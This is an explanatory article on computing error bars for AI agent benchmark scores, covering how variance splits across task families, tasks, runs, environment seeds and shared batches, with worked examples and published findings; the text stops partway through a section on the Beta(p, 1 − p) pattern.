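# Error bars for AI agent evaluations: splitting variance across tasks, runs and environments, and clustering standard errors

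## What an agent's score estimates and what its error bar should cover

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser, a code editor or a company's database. To find out how good an agent is, evaluators have it attempt a set of tasks, score each attempt as a success or failure, and report the average. Because that average comes from a limited number of attempts at a limited number of tasks, it will differ somewhat from the true value. An error bar estimates how large that difference is likely to be. How wide the bar should be depends on what the evaluators are trying to estimate, which they often do not state.

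### The data tree

A *task* is one problem or scenario, with its starting state and scoring rule. For example, a task might be a bug in a given codebase, with tests that the fix must pass. A *run* is one complete attempt at one task. Two runs of the same task can end differently because the model generates text partly at random, and a small early difference can change what the agent does later. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a blog post for the machine-learning conference ICLR, also attributes differences between runs to hardware that does not compute identically every time, randomness in the environment, and the evaluation procedure itself. Evaluators try to keep runs separate. In *Embodied Playground* (2026), a robotics benchmark, each run starts with a fresh environment and a fresh agent session, and the agent keeps no memory or files from earlier runs.

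The *environment seed* is the number or setting that fixes the random parts of the world the agent acts in, such as the starting state or the behaviour of a simulated user. In *GlyphBench* (2026), a collection of games and puzzles, repeating the same actions under the same seed reproduces the whole episode, including chance events. *WorkArena++* (2024), a benchmark of office work for web agents, has thousands of valid configurations for each task. The seed determines which ones the agent gets, and *WorkArena++* reserves seeds 0 to 9 for evaluation. Some evaluations run the agent several times under each seed, which adds a level between task and run. Others use a new seed for every run.

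A *task family* is a group of tasks with a common template, codebase or scenario. *EvoClawBench* (2026) has many families of exactly five tasks. One family covers sales and executive reporting, and its tasks, such as forecast variance and board packets, all end in similar business reports. An agent that mishandles the report format will probably score poorly on several of the five, so results within a family tend to be correlated.

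These levels form a tree. The running example has G = 8 families of 5 tasks each, which makes M = 40 tasks, and the agent gets N = 10 runs at every task:

```
Suite
├── Family 1
│   ├── Task 1 ── 10 runs
│   ├── Task 2 ── 10 runs
│   ├── Task 3 ── 10 runs
│   ├── Task 4 ── 10 runs
│   └── Task 5 ── 10 runs
├── Family 2 ── Tasks 6 to 10,  10 runs each
│   ...
└── Family 8 ── Tasks 36 to 40, 10 runs each

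8 families, 40 tasks, 400 runs, 40 failures
```

The observed failure rate is 40 out of 400, or 10%.

In practice, the tree of task families, tasks and runs is less regular. METR (2026), a research non-profit that measures how long a software task an agent can complete, has a suite of about 230 tasks in about 80 families, with 1 to 20 tasks per family. Each model typically attempts each task 8 times. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) report in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* that most papers on agents rely on a single run per task, so their trees do not branch at the run level.

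### Standard error, interval and coverage

Write a failure as 1 and a success as 0, and suppose the agent fails with probability 0.1. The *variance* of one outcome is its average squared distance from the mean. One time in ten the distance is 0.9, and nine times in ten it is 0.1, so the variance is 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09. An average over many outcomes moves around less than a single outcome does. If the n outcomes are independent, the variance of their average is 0.09/n. The square root of that is the *standard error*, the standard deviation the estimate would show if someone repeated the whole evaluation again and again. For a failure rate p the formula is

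SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

Suppose the agent runs once on each of the 40 tasks and fails 4 of them, a failure rate of 10%. The standard error is √(0.09/40) = 0.047, or 4.7 percentage points. The usual *95% interval* extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, from 0.7% to 19.3%. The formula is barely adequate with only four failures, and better methods exist. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends printing the standard error in parentheses under every score, along with the number of questions, as other sciences do.

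Any one 95% interval either contains the true failure rate or does not, so the 95% describes the method used to compute the interval. If evaluators repeated the evaluation many times and computed an interval each time, 95% of the intervals should contain the true rate. The share that actually does is the method's *coverage*. If only 70% of a method's "95%" intervals contain the true rate, its error bars are too short.

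All of this depends on what "repeated the evaluation" means. For an agent, it could mean running the agent again on the same 40 tasks, or collecting 40 new tasks of the same kind and running it on those.

Suppose two agents each fail 40 of 400 runs, with ten runs on each of 40 tasks. A *uniform* agent has a 10% chance of failing on every task, while a *patchy* agent always fails on four tasks and never fails on the other 36. Treating all 400 runs as independent gives both agents a naive standard error of √(0.09/400), or 1.5 points. This is correct for the uniform agent, whether the score is meant to estimate performance on these 40 tasks or on new ones, because the agent would fail new tasks at the same rate. It is wrong for the patchy agent in both cases. On the same 40 tasks, that agent's failure rate is always exactly 10%, so the standard error is zero. On 40 new tasks, its failure rate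 depends on how many are of the kind it fails, and running each task ten times doesn't reduce that uncertainty. The evaluators then have only 40 independent observations, and the standard error is √(0.09/40), or 4.7 points.

Most agents presumably fall somewhere in between, and splitting the variance between tasks and runs shows where. If the difficult tasks also fall into groups of related tasks, the uncertainty about new tasks is even larger, and clustered standard errors account for this.

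### These tasks, or tasks like them

The two readings of "repeat" correspond to two different quantities. The *fixed-suite target* is the agent's true average on exactly these tasks. The *population target* is its true average over all tasks of the kind the suite samples. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) state in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that evaluators can make the uncertainty about the fixed-suite target as small as they like by running enough independent attempts. They add that even if evaluators knew the agent's exact success probability on every task in the suite, they would still be uncertain about the population target because it also depends on tasks outside the suite.

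The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) makes the same distinction in *New Report*, its February 2026 announcement of a guide to statistical models for evaluation, using the terms "benchmark accuracy" and "generalized accuracy".

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates the two targets with an example. A model answers 100 true-or-false questions and gets 50 right. It is deterministic, so it will give the same answers every time and there is no run-to-run noise. If we draw another 100 questions from the same source, each has about a 50% chance of being one the model gets right, so the number of right answers has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5. A score of 45 or 55 on the new questions would be ordinary. Wang adds a second deterministic model that gets 52 right, and points out that nobody should call it reliably better, although it will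 beat the first model on these 100 questions every time.

Some agents are nearly deterministic. *cua-speedrun* (2026) ran GPT-6 Astra under five seeds on the same 50 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer work. The agent earned full credit on 42 tasks all five times, on two tasks four times, and on six tasks never, for a full-credit rate of 87.2%. Rerunning the same 50 tasks would move that rate by roughly half a percentage point. For new tasks of the same kind, the standard error, calculated in the ordinary way from the 50 task averages, is about 4.6 points. An error bar based only on the agreement between runs would therefore be far too narrow for predicting performance on new tasks.

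Lowering the sampling temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, can increase the variance between questions, though some evaluators do it to get a steadier score. Miller gives a true-or-false example in which the model's chance of a right answer varies evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. At temperature zero, the model is always right where its chance was above one half and always wrong elsewhere. The answers are no longer random, but the variance between questions triples, from 1/12 to 1/4. On 100 questions, the part of the standard error that comes from the choice of questions rises from 2.9 points to 5. Averaging repeated answers at the original temperature could have brought the total standard error close to 2.9 points.

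### When each target is right

Some claims are about a particular list of tasks. Wang gives the example of a driving-theory test whose questions are public. A learner who can answer those questions has done what the test asks. The same holds for a handful of important unsolved problems, where the goal is to solve those particular problems. Similarly, a developer who reruns the same 40 tasks as a regression test after each change wants to know whether the agent got worse on those 40. An error bar that allowed for other tasks would hide real changes.

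*A Jagged Frontier* (Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) is unusually open about what its error bars cover. It tests whether coding agents still fix bugs after the surrounding code is rewritten without changing its behaviour, using 28 tasks from one benchmark and 26 from another. It calls its inference "fixed-population" and says that its intervals reflect variation between runs on those tasks, but not the sampling of tasks. Such intervals are well suited to showing that the effect exists on some tasks, but less suited to estimating its size in general. In the worst case, the score fell by an average of 6.7 points over 26 tasks, and three tasks accounted for about two-thirds of the drop. The other 23 fell by about 2.5 points on average, so a different draw of 26 tasks could easily have given a much smaller drop, or a larger one. The paper closes with a concern about agents in real-world codebases,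 which is a claim about a wider population than its intervals cover.

Claims about deployment nearly always concern a wider population of tasks than the benchmark contains. A company that lets an agent handle refunds will send it new cases, not the 40 in the test suite. Wang takes the strict view that the specific questions in most evaluations are of no interest in themselves, so it is a mistake to ignore the uncertainty that comes from choosing them. NIST lets evaluators decide which accuracy to estimate but asks them to state it explicitly. This matters because the same calculation can be right for one kind of accuracy and wrong for the other. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, NIST found that the textbook interval (the standard deviation of the question scores over the square root of their number) is valid for generalized accuracy but much too wide for benchmark accuracy.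 Some pairs of models differed significantly on the benchmark itself but not on the wider population of questions.

METR's headline measure is a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model completes with 50% probability. METR says the choice of tasks in its suite is the main source of uncertainty in this estimate, often a factor of two in either direction. When METR left out the roughly 15% of tasks that are public, Claude Opus 4.6's estimated horizon fell from about 12 hours to about 7. Almost all of that drop came from removing RE-Bench, a group of five tasks.

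### Where the population comes from

A population target requires a population, and for most suites nobody has listed one. Miller's paper brought a standard statistical assumption to language-model evaluation, that the questions were drawn at random from a "hypothetical, infinite, unseen" super-population of questions. Anthropic's companion post, *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), describes a "question universe" and the "luck of the draw" in choosing from it. Under this assumption, evaluators can draw conclusions that extend to questions they never asked, and these should generally hold on a new evaluation with the same spread of difficulty. Before Miller's paper, the field usually printed the highest score in bold, often without testing whether the lead was more than chance.

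Few benchmarks draw their tasks at random. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 17.1% used random sampling for at least some of their items, and 7.0% used only random sampling. Authors wrote new items by hand for 43.3% of the benchmarks. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. The review runs to 2024 and includes many plain question-and-answer tests, but there is little reason to expect agent benchmarks to do better, because agent tasks are more expensive to build than exam questions.

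METR's suite, for example, was not drawn at random, and METR is open about how its tasks were chosen. In a January note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) explains that its staff mostly write tasks that models cannot do yet but may manage within a year or two, which leaves room for selection bias. METR also concedes that the distribution behind the suite is not very well defined. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) base their formal statistics on tasks drawn at random from a distribution, but they describe the suite's 228 hand-designed tasks only as "thought to be sampled" from one.

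The assumption of random sampling is more plausible at some levels of the tree than at others. *WorkArena++* picks task instances with a random number generator, so its results can support claims about other configurations of the same tasks. But designers chose the task types deliberately. In general, the runs and seeds near the bottom of the tree are drawn at random, while the levels at the top mostly are not.

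The population error bar is still worth computing for a hand-built suite. Leaving out the variance from the choice of tasks amounts to assuming that no other tasks exist, which is a worse assumption than random sampling. But the bar only estimates roughly how far the score would move if the same people built another suite in the same way. It doesn't cover the difference between the tasks they build and the work an agent does in deployment.

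That distance can be large, and more data will not shrink it. Milletarì and Kundu describe a population with two kinds of task. The agent succeeds 20% of the time on the first kind, which makes up three-quarters of the population, and 80% of the time on the second. The true average is 35%. With enough runs and tasks, a suite with equal numbers of both kinds would converge on 50%, with an error bar close to zero. Bean and colleagues describe a real way such a mismatch can arise. The AIME, a school mathematics competition, forbids calculators, so its problems use numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model's AIME score therefore doesn't measure how well it handles large numbers, which language models struggle with.

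*Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) accordingly asks researchers to justify how they selected benchmark problems and, if they chose them for convenience, to discuss how far the conclusions generalize. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) goes further and argues that even a representative sample needs a theoretical case for why these tasks, with these definitions of an error, measure the ability in question. In the running example, someone who wants to turn "10% of runs failed" into "about 10% of customers' requests will fail" has to argue that the eight families resemble what customers ask for. Evidence for that has to come from the tasks and the customers' requests, because the 400 outcomes don't show whether the two are similar.

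## Splitting the variance into tasks, runs and environment seeds

Evaluators place a real agent between the uniform and patchy extremes by splitting the variance of its score into a part due to the tasks and a part due to the runs.

### The task term and the run term

Let pᵢ be the agent's true failure probability on task i, the share of runs it would fail over unlimited attempts. Across the population of tasks, pᵢ has mean p and variance τ², the *between-task variance*. The outcome of a single run of task i has variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), and the average of this variance over tasks is σ², the *within-task variance*.

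Chance enters the score twice, once when evaluators draw the tasks and again when the agent runs them. The *law of total variance* says that the total variance is the average variance for a fixed set of tasks, plus the variance that the choice of tasks would cause on its own. Milletarì and Kundu apply it to an agent's mean score:

1. Keep the M tasks fixed. The mean of N independent runs on task i has variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/N. The score averages M of these means, so its variance is their sum divided by M². Averaged over possible draws of tasks, that comes to σ²/(MN).
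2. Now suppose evaluators knew every pᵢ exactly. The score would be the average of M probabilities, and from one independent draw of tasks to another its variance would be τ²/M.
3. Add the two:

Var(score) = τ²/M + σ²/(MN)

Increasing the number of runs, N, shrinks only the run term, σ²/(MN), while adding tasks also shrinks the task term, τ²/M. In Miller's temperature example, the chance of a right answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1, so τ² is 1/12 and σ² is 1/6. Asking each question twice then cuts the variance of the score by a third, and asking it six times cuts it by five-ninths, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds.

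When every outcome is 0 or 1, the two components sum to p(1 − p), because the within-task variance σ² is the average of pᵢ minus the average of pᵢ², and τ² is the average of pᵢ² minus p². Any agent with a 10% failure rate therefore has a total variance of 0.09, which is all σ² for the uniform agent and all τ² for the patchy agent.

### Why runs on one task are correlated

Milletarì and Kundu reach the same formula a second way, which shows what goes wrong when evaluators treat all runs as independent. The *covariance* of two outcomes measures how much they tend to depart from the average together. The variance of a sum is the total of the covariances of every outcome with every outcome, including itself. With two tasks and three runs each, the covariances form this grid:

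```
                 Task 1                  Task 2
           run 1  run 2  run 3     run 1  run 2  run 3
Task 1
  run 1    τ²+σ²   τ²     τ²         0      0      0
  run 2     τ²    τ²+σ²   τ²         0      0      0
  run 3     τ²     τ²    τ²+σ²       0      0      0
Task 2
  run 1      0      0      0       τ²+σ²   τ²     τ²
  run 2      0      0      0        τ²    τ²+σ²   τ²
  run 3      0      0      0        τ²     τ²    τ²+σ²
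```

Each task has its own block in the covariance matrix. The entries outside the blocks are zero because evaluators drew the tasks independently. Inside a block, two different runs have covariance τ² because they use the same randomly drawn task, even though the agent keeps no memory between runs. If the first run fails, the task is probably hard, so the second run is more likely to fail too. Once the task's pᵢ is known, the first failure doesn't change the second run's chance of failing, so the correlation matters for the population target but disappears for the fixed-suite target.

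The *intraclass correlation* is the share of the total variance that lies between tasks:

ρ = τ²/(τ² + σ²)

ρ is also the correlation between two runs on the same task. It is 0 for the uniform agent and 1 for the patchy agent. In the running example, τ² and σ² are both 0.045, so ρ is 0.5. The agent fails 10% of runs overall, but after one failure on a task, the next run on that task has a 55% chance of failing.

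The grid for 400 runs has 160,000 entries. The 400 on the diagonal are 0.09 each and add up to 36. The 3,600 off-diagonal entries inside the blocks are 0.045 each and add up to 162. Dividing the total of 198 by 400² gives a variance of 0.00124, which matches the formula. The naive calculation counts only the diagonal entries.

Milletarì and Kundu also simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each, with failure probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. The standard error was 7.3 points when they kept the runs grouped by task and 2.5 points when they pooled all 400 runs. As they added runs, up to 100 per task, the pooled standard error kept shrinking, but the grouped one still reflected the uncertainty from having only 20 tasks.

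In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) propose reporting ρ beside accuracy as a measure of how consistent an agent is. But ρ depends on the task suite as well as the agent. A low ρ can mean that the agent is erratic or, as they acknowledge, that the tasks are about equally hard. A high ρ means that repeated runs on the same tasks add little information about how the agent would do on new ones.

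### The running example, with families

So far the calculation has treated the 40 tasks as independent draws, but they come in 8 families of 5. The between-task variance of 0.045 therefore splits into 0.015 between families and 0.030 between tasks in the same family. The variance between runs is another 0.045, so the total is 0.09, or 0.1 × 0.9.

| Source | Variance | Independent draws | Contribution to the variance of the score | Share |
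|---|---|---|---|---|
| Families | 0.015 | 8 | 0.001875 | 68.5% |
| Tasks within a family | 0.030 | 40 | 0.000750 | 27.4% |
| Runs within a task | 0.045 | 400 | 0.000113 | 4.1% |
| Total | 0.090 | | 0.002738 | 100% |

Families have the smallest variance but contribute most to the uncertainty, because there are only eight of them. Runs account for half of the variance of a single outcome but only 4% of the variance of the score, so doubling the number of runs to 800 would lower the score's variance by about 2%. For the fixed-suite target, only the run term contributes to the variance.

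When tasks come in families, 16,000 of the zeros in the covariance grid become 0.015. These are the entries for pairs of runs on different tasks in the same family. Together they add 240 to the sum, more than the 198 from all the other entries.

The numbers are invented, but an even split between tasks and runs is realistic. Wang found that the Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution fits models' success rates on individual questions well, and it implies that exactly half of the variance is between questions. At a 10% failure rate, the distribution describes an agent that almost never fails on most tasks and almost always fails on a few.

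### Environment seeds within tasks

Some of the difference between runs comes from the environment. One seed may produce a patient simulated user and another an impatient one. Let ω² be the variance of the agent's true failure probability from seed to seed within a task, averaged over tasks. Then σ² covers only the differences that remain between runs under the same seed. If each task has S seeds of its own, with N runs per seed, applying the law of total variance again inside each task gives

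Var(score) = τ²/M + ω²/(MS) + σ²/(MSN)

The divisors are the numbers of independent draws: M tasks, MS seeds and MSN runs.

If every run gets a new seed, as in the running example, ω² and σ² have the same divisor, so evaluators can treat them as one component. Suppose that a third of the example's run variance, 0.015 out of 0.045, comes from seeds. With ten seeds per task and one run on each, seeds and runs together contribute 0.00011 to the variance of the score. With one seed per task and ten runs on it, they contribute 0.00045, four times as much. In the second design, evaluators couldn't tell an unlucky seed from a hard task, so ω² would end up in the estimate of τ². An error bar for new tasks would still include the seed variance, but one for the same tasks under new seeds would omit it.

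In *Luck Is Not Skill*, Sakib (2026) found that the schedule of tool faults accounted for close to a third of the variance in a small tool-using agent's results on a task. The agent worked in a simulated back office, with the fault rate set high enough to matter. A seeded schedule decided which tool calls would fail, and the agent made 8 attempts at each of 16 tasks under each of 8 schedules. Not all of the remaining variance is the agent's own randomness, because some attempts recover from a fault that ruins others. Sakib also gives a formula for how much information is lost when runs share a schedule. If schedules account for 35% of the variance, eight runs under one schedule estimate the average on that task only about as precisely as 2.3 runs under separate schedules.

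Evaluation software often determines which design evaluators use. MASEval's *Seeding for Reproducibility* describes a system that derives each component's seed from a global seed, the task and the repetition number, so by default every run gets new seeds. Turning off one setting keeps a component's seed constant across repetitions, so S = 1 for that component. Seeds for the language model are less dependable, because OpenAI accepts a seed but does not guarantee identical output, and Anthropic's models do not support one. Some run variance therefore usually remains even when evaluators fix every seed they can.

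Nesting can also come from the task itself. In *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* (2026), an agent writes a software library, and the benchmark scores programs built on it. A flaw in the library can affect all those programs, so the benchmark counts each library with its programs as one observation.

### Seeds, servers and days shared by all tasks

The nested formula assumes that each task draws its own seeds. Often all tasks share one seed, or the whole suite runs on one server on one day. If the server is slow and tool calls time out, the failure rate can rise on all 40 tasks at once. Statisticians call tasks and days *crossed* when every task runs on every day.

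Call one pass through the whole suite under one shared condition a *batch*, and let β² be the variance of the shared shock from batch to batch. With B batches and N runs per task in each,

Var(score) = τ²/M + β²/B + σ²/(MBN)

The β² term is not divided by M, so adding tasks does not reduce it. If the shock has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, an evaluation done in one day has an extra variance of 0.0004, whether it has 40 tasks or 4,000. Spreading the same ten runs per task over five days, two per day, would cut that to 0.00008. A day may also affect some tasks more than others. The variance from this effect is divided by MB, so it does shrink as tasks are added.

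Messing's *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) applies the same rule to prompts and to language models used as judges. If all items share one prompt and one judge, adding items narrows the naive interval but does not remove any shift that the prompt and judge may have caused in the score. In Messing's simulations, naive 95% intervals therefore contained the true value less often as the number of items grew. For benchmarks scored by a language model, *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) similarly calls more items "futile" against a component that they do not average out.

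There is some evidence that the time of testing matters. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, gave a fixed version of GPT-4o the same physics task ten times every three hours for about three months. Daily and weekly cycles accounted for about 20% of the variance in the ten-answer averages, and they suggest server load as a possible cause. The share is this large because averaging ten answers removes most of the ordinary noise. By their figures, the cycles made up only about 2% of the variance of a single answer. But that 2% is a variance of 0.0014, about twelve times the run term in the running example, and it would not average out if all tasks shared the same cycles. The study used only one task, so it is unknown whether they do.

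Other tests found little difference between days. *Agents of Discovery* (2025) ran an agent built on GPT-4.1 over five days, including a weekend. Responses came faster at the weekend, but average results stayed fairly stable. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026) sent 100 requests to a language model that ranks answers, then sent the same requests again 24 hours later. Only 78 produced the same ranking both times. The researchers first called this "overnight drift". They then repeated the requests five times within each of two days and five times across the days. The median agreement was 0.805 on the same day and 0.800 across days, so the drift was ordinary run noise.

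Evaluators therefore can't identify a shared shock from one rerun on another day. They need repeats within days to measure the run noise and repeats across days to check for variation beyond it. This is easier when a suite is cheap to run. *GardenBench* (2026), for instance, costs less than $50 to run in full, so its makers can run it daily.

### Estimating the components

Evaluators don't know the true pᵢ and have to estimate the components from outcomes. Let yᵢⱼ be the outcome of run j on task i, ȳᵢ the observed failure rate on that task, and ȳ the overall rate. The estimate of the within-task variance is

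σ̂² = (1/M) Σᵢ [ Σⱼ (yᵢⱼ − ȳᵢ)² / (N − 1) ]

For a task with 3 failures in 10 runs, the part in square brackets is 2.1/9, or 0.233. Squared distances from the observed rate ȳᵢ are, on average, smaller than those from the true pᵢ, because ȳᵢ is calculated from the same runs. Dividing by N − 1 instead of N corrects for this. With two runs per task, dividing by N would halve the estimate. When tasks have different numbers of runs, Mustahsan and colleagues weight each task's variance by its number of runs minus one.

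For the between-task variance, start with the spread of the observed task rates:

V = Σᵢ (ȳᵢ − ȳ)² / (M − 1)

V is too large as an estimate of τ², because the observed rates would differ by chance even if every task were equally hard. For independent tasks, its expected value is τ² + σ²/N, so the estimate is

τ̂² = V − σ̂²/N

The subtraction matters most when each task has few runs. In the running example, the true τ² is 0.045, and run noise adds 0.0045 to V with ten runs per task and 0.0225 with two. An error bar on new, independent tasks needs no subtraction, because V/M already estimates the whole variance of the score. Adding a run term would count the run noise twice.

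Mustahsan and colleagues leave out the subtraction. Their estimate of ρ for GPT-4o on the hardest level of GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, falls from 0.428 with 2 runs per question to 0.304 with 64. They attribute the fall to estimates from few runs exaggerating the differences between questions. Leaving out the subtraction is enough to explain it. If the true ρ is about 0.30, the uncorrected formula should give roughly 0.48 with 2 runs, 0.35 with 8 (they report 0.341) and 0.30 with 64.

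Adding tasks does not remove this bias, because every task has it. Wang used five answers per question to estimate the between-question variance of the difference between two models on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems. Without the correction, the estimate was off by about 70% even with 2,000 resampled questions. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), which compares agent configurations, makes the correction and uses only cells with at least three completed runs.

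### When the estimate comes out negative

The estimate τ̂² can be negative, even though a variance cannot, if the task rates happen to differ by less than the run noise predicts. For the uniform agent, this should happen about half the time. The usual remedy is to set a negative estimate to zero, as *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), a study of automated essay scoring, does, citing standard measurement texts. Even when the estimate is zero, the tasks may still differ by an amount too small to detect with this much data.

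Setting negative values to zero also pushes the average estimate up, because the positive errors remain. Sakib does this when estimating the share of variance due to schedules, and reports that the estimate would average about 0.03 even if schedules had no effect. An average of τ̂² over several suites should therefore use the raw values, including the negative ones.

An estimate far below zero may mean that the tasks share seeds. If all tasks use the same ten seeds, a hard seed raises the failure rate on every task equally. The seeds then add to the differences between runs within each task but not to the differences between task averages, so the formula subtracts too much.

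### Run noise from whole-suite totals

Some evaluators measure run noise by running the whole suite a few times and calculating the variance of the suite averages. Wang shows how much precision this loses by simulating a model that answers 100 questions five times each, with even odds of being right. One method takes the variance of the five suite averages. The other calculates the variance among the five answers to each question, averages it over the questions, and divides by 100. Both methods estimate the same quantity, but across 10,000 simulated datasets, the estimates from suite averages had about 500 times the variance. Their typical error was about 70% of the true value, compared with 3% for the question-by-question method.

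The totals don't show which question each answer belongs to. How much precision this loses depends on the failure rate. If the agent fails 10% of the time on every task, the same calculation gives a factor of about 33 instead of 500. Using the per-question information is still a large gain in precision, and it requires no extra runs.

The task-by-task method works only if the runs on different tasks are independent. Wang gives the example of a training seed, which can break this independence by shifting a model's answers to many questions together. Dividing by the number of tasks then shrinks the shared shock as if each task had its own seed, so the variance estimate is too small. The batch totals include the full shock. Evaluators who suspect a shared shock can calculate the variance both ways and use the difference to estimate β². With only five batches, this estimate will be very rough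 and useful only for detecting large shocks. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) handles shared seeds by averaging the three episodes under each seed and calculating uncertainty from the ten seed averages.

### What one run per task can reveal

With a single run per task, N − 1 is zero, so σ̂² is undefined. The variance of the outcomes estimates τ² + σ², but it doesn't show how much of that sum is τ². The uniform and patchy agents would both be expected to fail about 4 of 40 tasks, and the 40 outcomes would not distinguish them. If the tasks are independent, evaluators need only the total variance to calculate an error bar for new tasks. But they can't calculate one for the same 40 tasks, or tell whether more runs would help. They can still see whether failures concentrate in certain families, because each family has five tasks.

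More elaborate statistical models do not solve this problem. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) analyses leaderboard data that mostly has one run for each combination of benchmark, task, model and scaffold (the software that connects the model to its tools). Adding a separate term for each combination only absorbed variance previously counted as noise. Evaluators also cannot assume that σ² is zero just because they set the sampling temperature to zero. Bjarnason and colleagues found differences between runs at temperature zero, which they attribute to the software that runs the model and to the environment.

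A second run of each task is enough for a first estimate. With two runs, σ̂² is half the share of tasks on which they disagree. Out of 40 tasks, the two runs would on average disagree on about seven for the uniform agent, between three and four for the running example, and none for the patchy agent.

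## How large each source of variance has turned out to be

Run noise is the easiest source of variance to measure because evaluators only have to rerun the same suite, so most published figures describe it. Fewer describe variance across tasks, and very few describe variance across environments.

### Run noise on a fixed suite

Bjarnason and colleagues measured run noise on SWE-bench Verified, a suite of 500 GitHub issues that an agent must resolve so that automated tests pass. They combined three models with two scaffolds and two temperature settings, and ran each of the twelve configurations on all 500 tasks ten times, for 60,000 runs in total. Within a configuration, the highest and lowest scores for a full pass through the suite differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and the standard deviation of a single pass's score was 0.7 to 1.8 points. These figures include no task variance because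 every pass used the same tasks.

In all six comparisons, the standard deviation was at least as large at temperature zero as at the model's usual setting. For example, two runs began with the same 93 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning about a bug in the web framework Django. Then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and solved the task.

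A standard deviation of 1.8 points looks small only because each pass averages over 500 tasks. If the tasks' outcomes are independent within a pass, the within-task variance of a single run, σ², is 500 times the variance of a pass. The agent DeepSWE-preview had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, so its σ² was 500 × 0.015², or about 0.11. Its success rate was 34.4%, so its total variance was 0.344 × 0.656, or 0.23, and runs accounted for half of it. By the same calculation, runs account for an average of 49% of the variance across all twelve configurations and tasks for 51%, so ρ is about 0.5.

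The values for individual configurations range from 18% to 93%, but they are much less reliable because a variance estimated from ten totals is typically off by almost half its value. Repeated attempts at the same task give a better estimate. With one scaffold, the model Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of tasks on an average attempt, 76.2% at least once in five attempts, and 49.1% on all five. A beta distribution (a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1) matches those three figures when ρ is about 0.7. For DeepSWE-preview, the corresponding figures of 34.4%, 52.9% and 15.5% suggest a ρ of about 0.6.

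*Accelerate Bench* (2026), in which agents make programs run faster, shows how much of this noise averages out over a suite. Eight agents attempted every task three times. The same agent's reward on the same task varied by 6.9 to 13.2 points on average, while its benchmark score varied by only 0.6 to 3.9 points between rounds. A standard deviation estimated from three rounds is very rough, but the same two agents came first and second in every round.

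### How much lies between tasks

Evaluators can measure ρ directly only if they have repeated runs and keep the results separate for each task. Mustahsan and colleagues collected 64 attempts at each of GAIA's 165 questions from two models with web search. GPT-4o had a ρ of 0.56 on the easiest level, 0.66 on the middle level and 0.30 on the hardest. GPT-5's values were 0.77, 0.75 and 0.63.

They also tested eight models, some with web search, on 50 questions from FRAMES, which requires combining facts from several documents. ρ ranged from 0.50 to 0.74. GPT-5 was the most accurate and had the lowest ρ, but on GAIA its ρ was higher than GPT-4o's at every level, so a more capable agent doesn't always have a higher or lower ρ. GPT-4o without search succeeded on 38% of its 3,200 attempts at the FRAMES questions. The 95% interval still ran from 26% to 50% because there were only 50 questions.

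Mustahsan and colleagues conclude that ρ settles after 8 to 16 trials per question on GAIA's two easier levels and about 32 on the hardest. Most of that apparent settling comes from the subtraction missing from their estimator. Correcting their published values for every level changes the result:

| GAIA level and model | 2 trials, as published | 2 trials, corrected | 64 trials, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
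| Level 1, GPT-4o | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Level 1, GPT-5 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Level 2, GPT-4o | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Level 2, GPT-5 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Level 3, GPT-4o | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Level 3, GPT-5 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

In five of the six rows, two trials give nearly the same estimate as 64. The published values change so smoothly with the number of trials that they are probably averages over many subsets, and estimates from single pairs of trials would vary more. Still, a pilot study with two to four runs per task seems enough for a usable estimate if it has enough tasks. Extra trials cannot make up for a small number of tasks, such as the 26 questions in GAIA's hardest level.

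Coding agents also show large differences between tasks. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, Nguyen (2026) ran a small agent built on Google's Gemma 4 E4B eight times on each of 128 tasks. The agent never solved 83 of them and always solved 10, so all the observed run noise came from the other 35. If the number of successes per task on those 35 were spread evenly from one to seven, the agent's overall success rate would be about 21%, σ² would be about 0.06, or roughly a third of the total variance, and ρ would be about 0.65.

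The highest values of ρ come from a recent, much stronger agent, GPT-6 Astra. Its full-credit results in *cua-speedrun* give a ρ of about 0.93. A second set of five runs, with a faster input and output system, gives about 0.83. In that set, the agent earned full credit in all five runs on 40 of the 50 tasks, in four runs on four tasks, in one run on one task and in no runs on five tasks. Only the task seed changed between runs, so these figures count any seed variance as run noise.

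### The Beta(p, 1 − p) pattern

In data from many benchmarks and more than 100,000 pairs of models, Wang found that a model's success rates on individual questions follow a Beta(p, 1 − p) pattern, where p is the model's average success rate.

A Beta(a, b) distribution has mean a/(a + b) and variance ab/[(a + b)²(a + b + 1)]. With a = p and b = 1 − p, the sum a + b is 1, so the between-task variance is

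τ² = p(1 − p)/2

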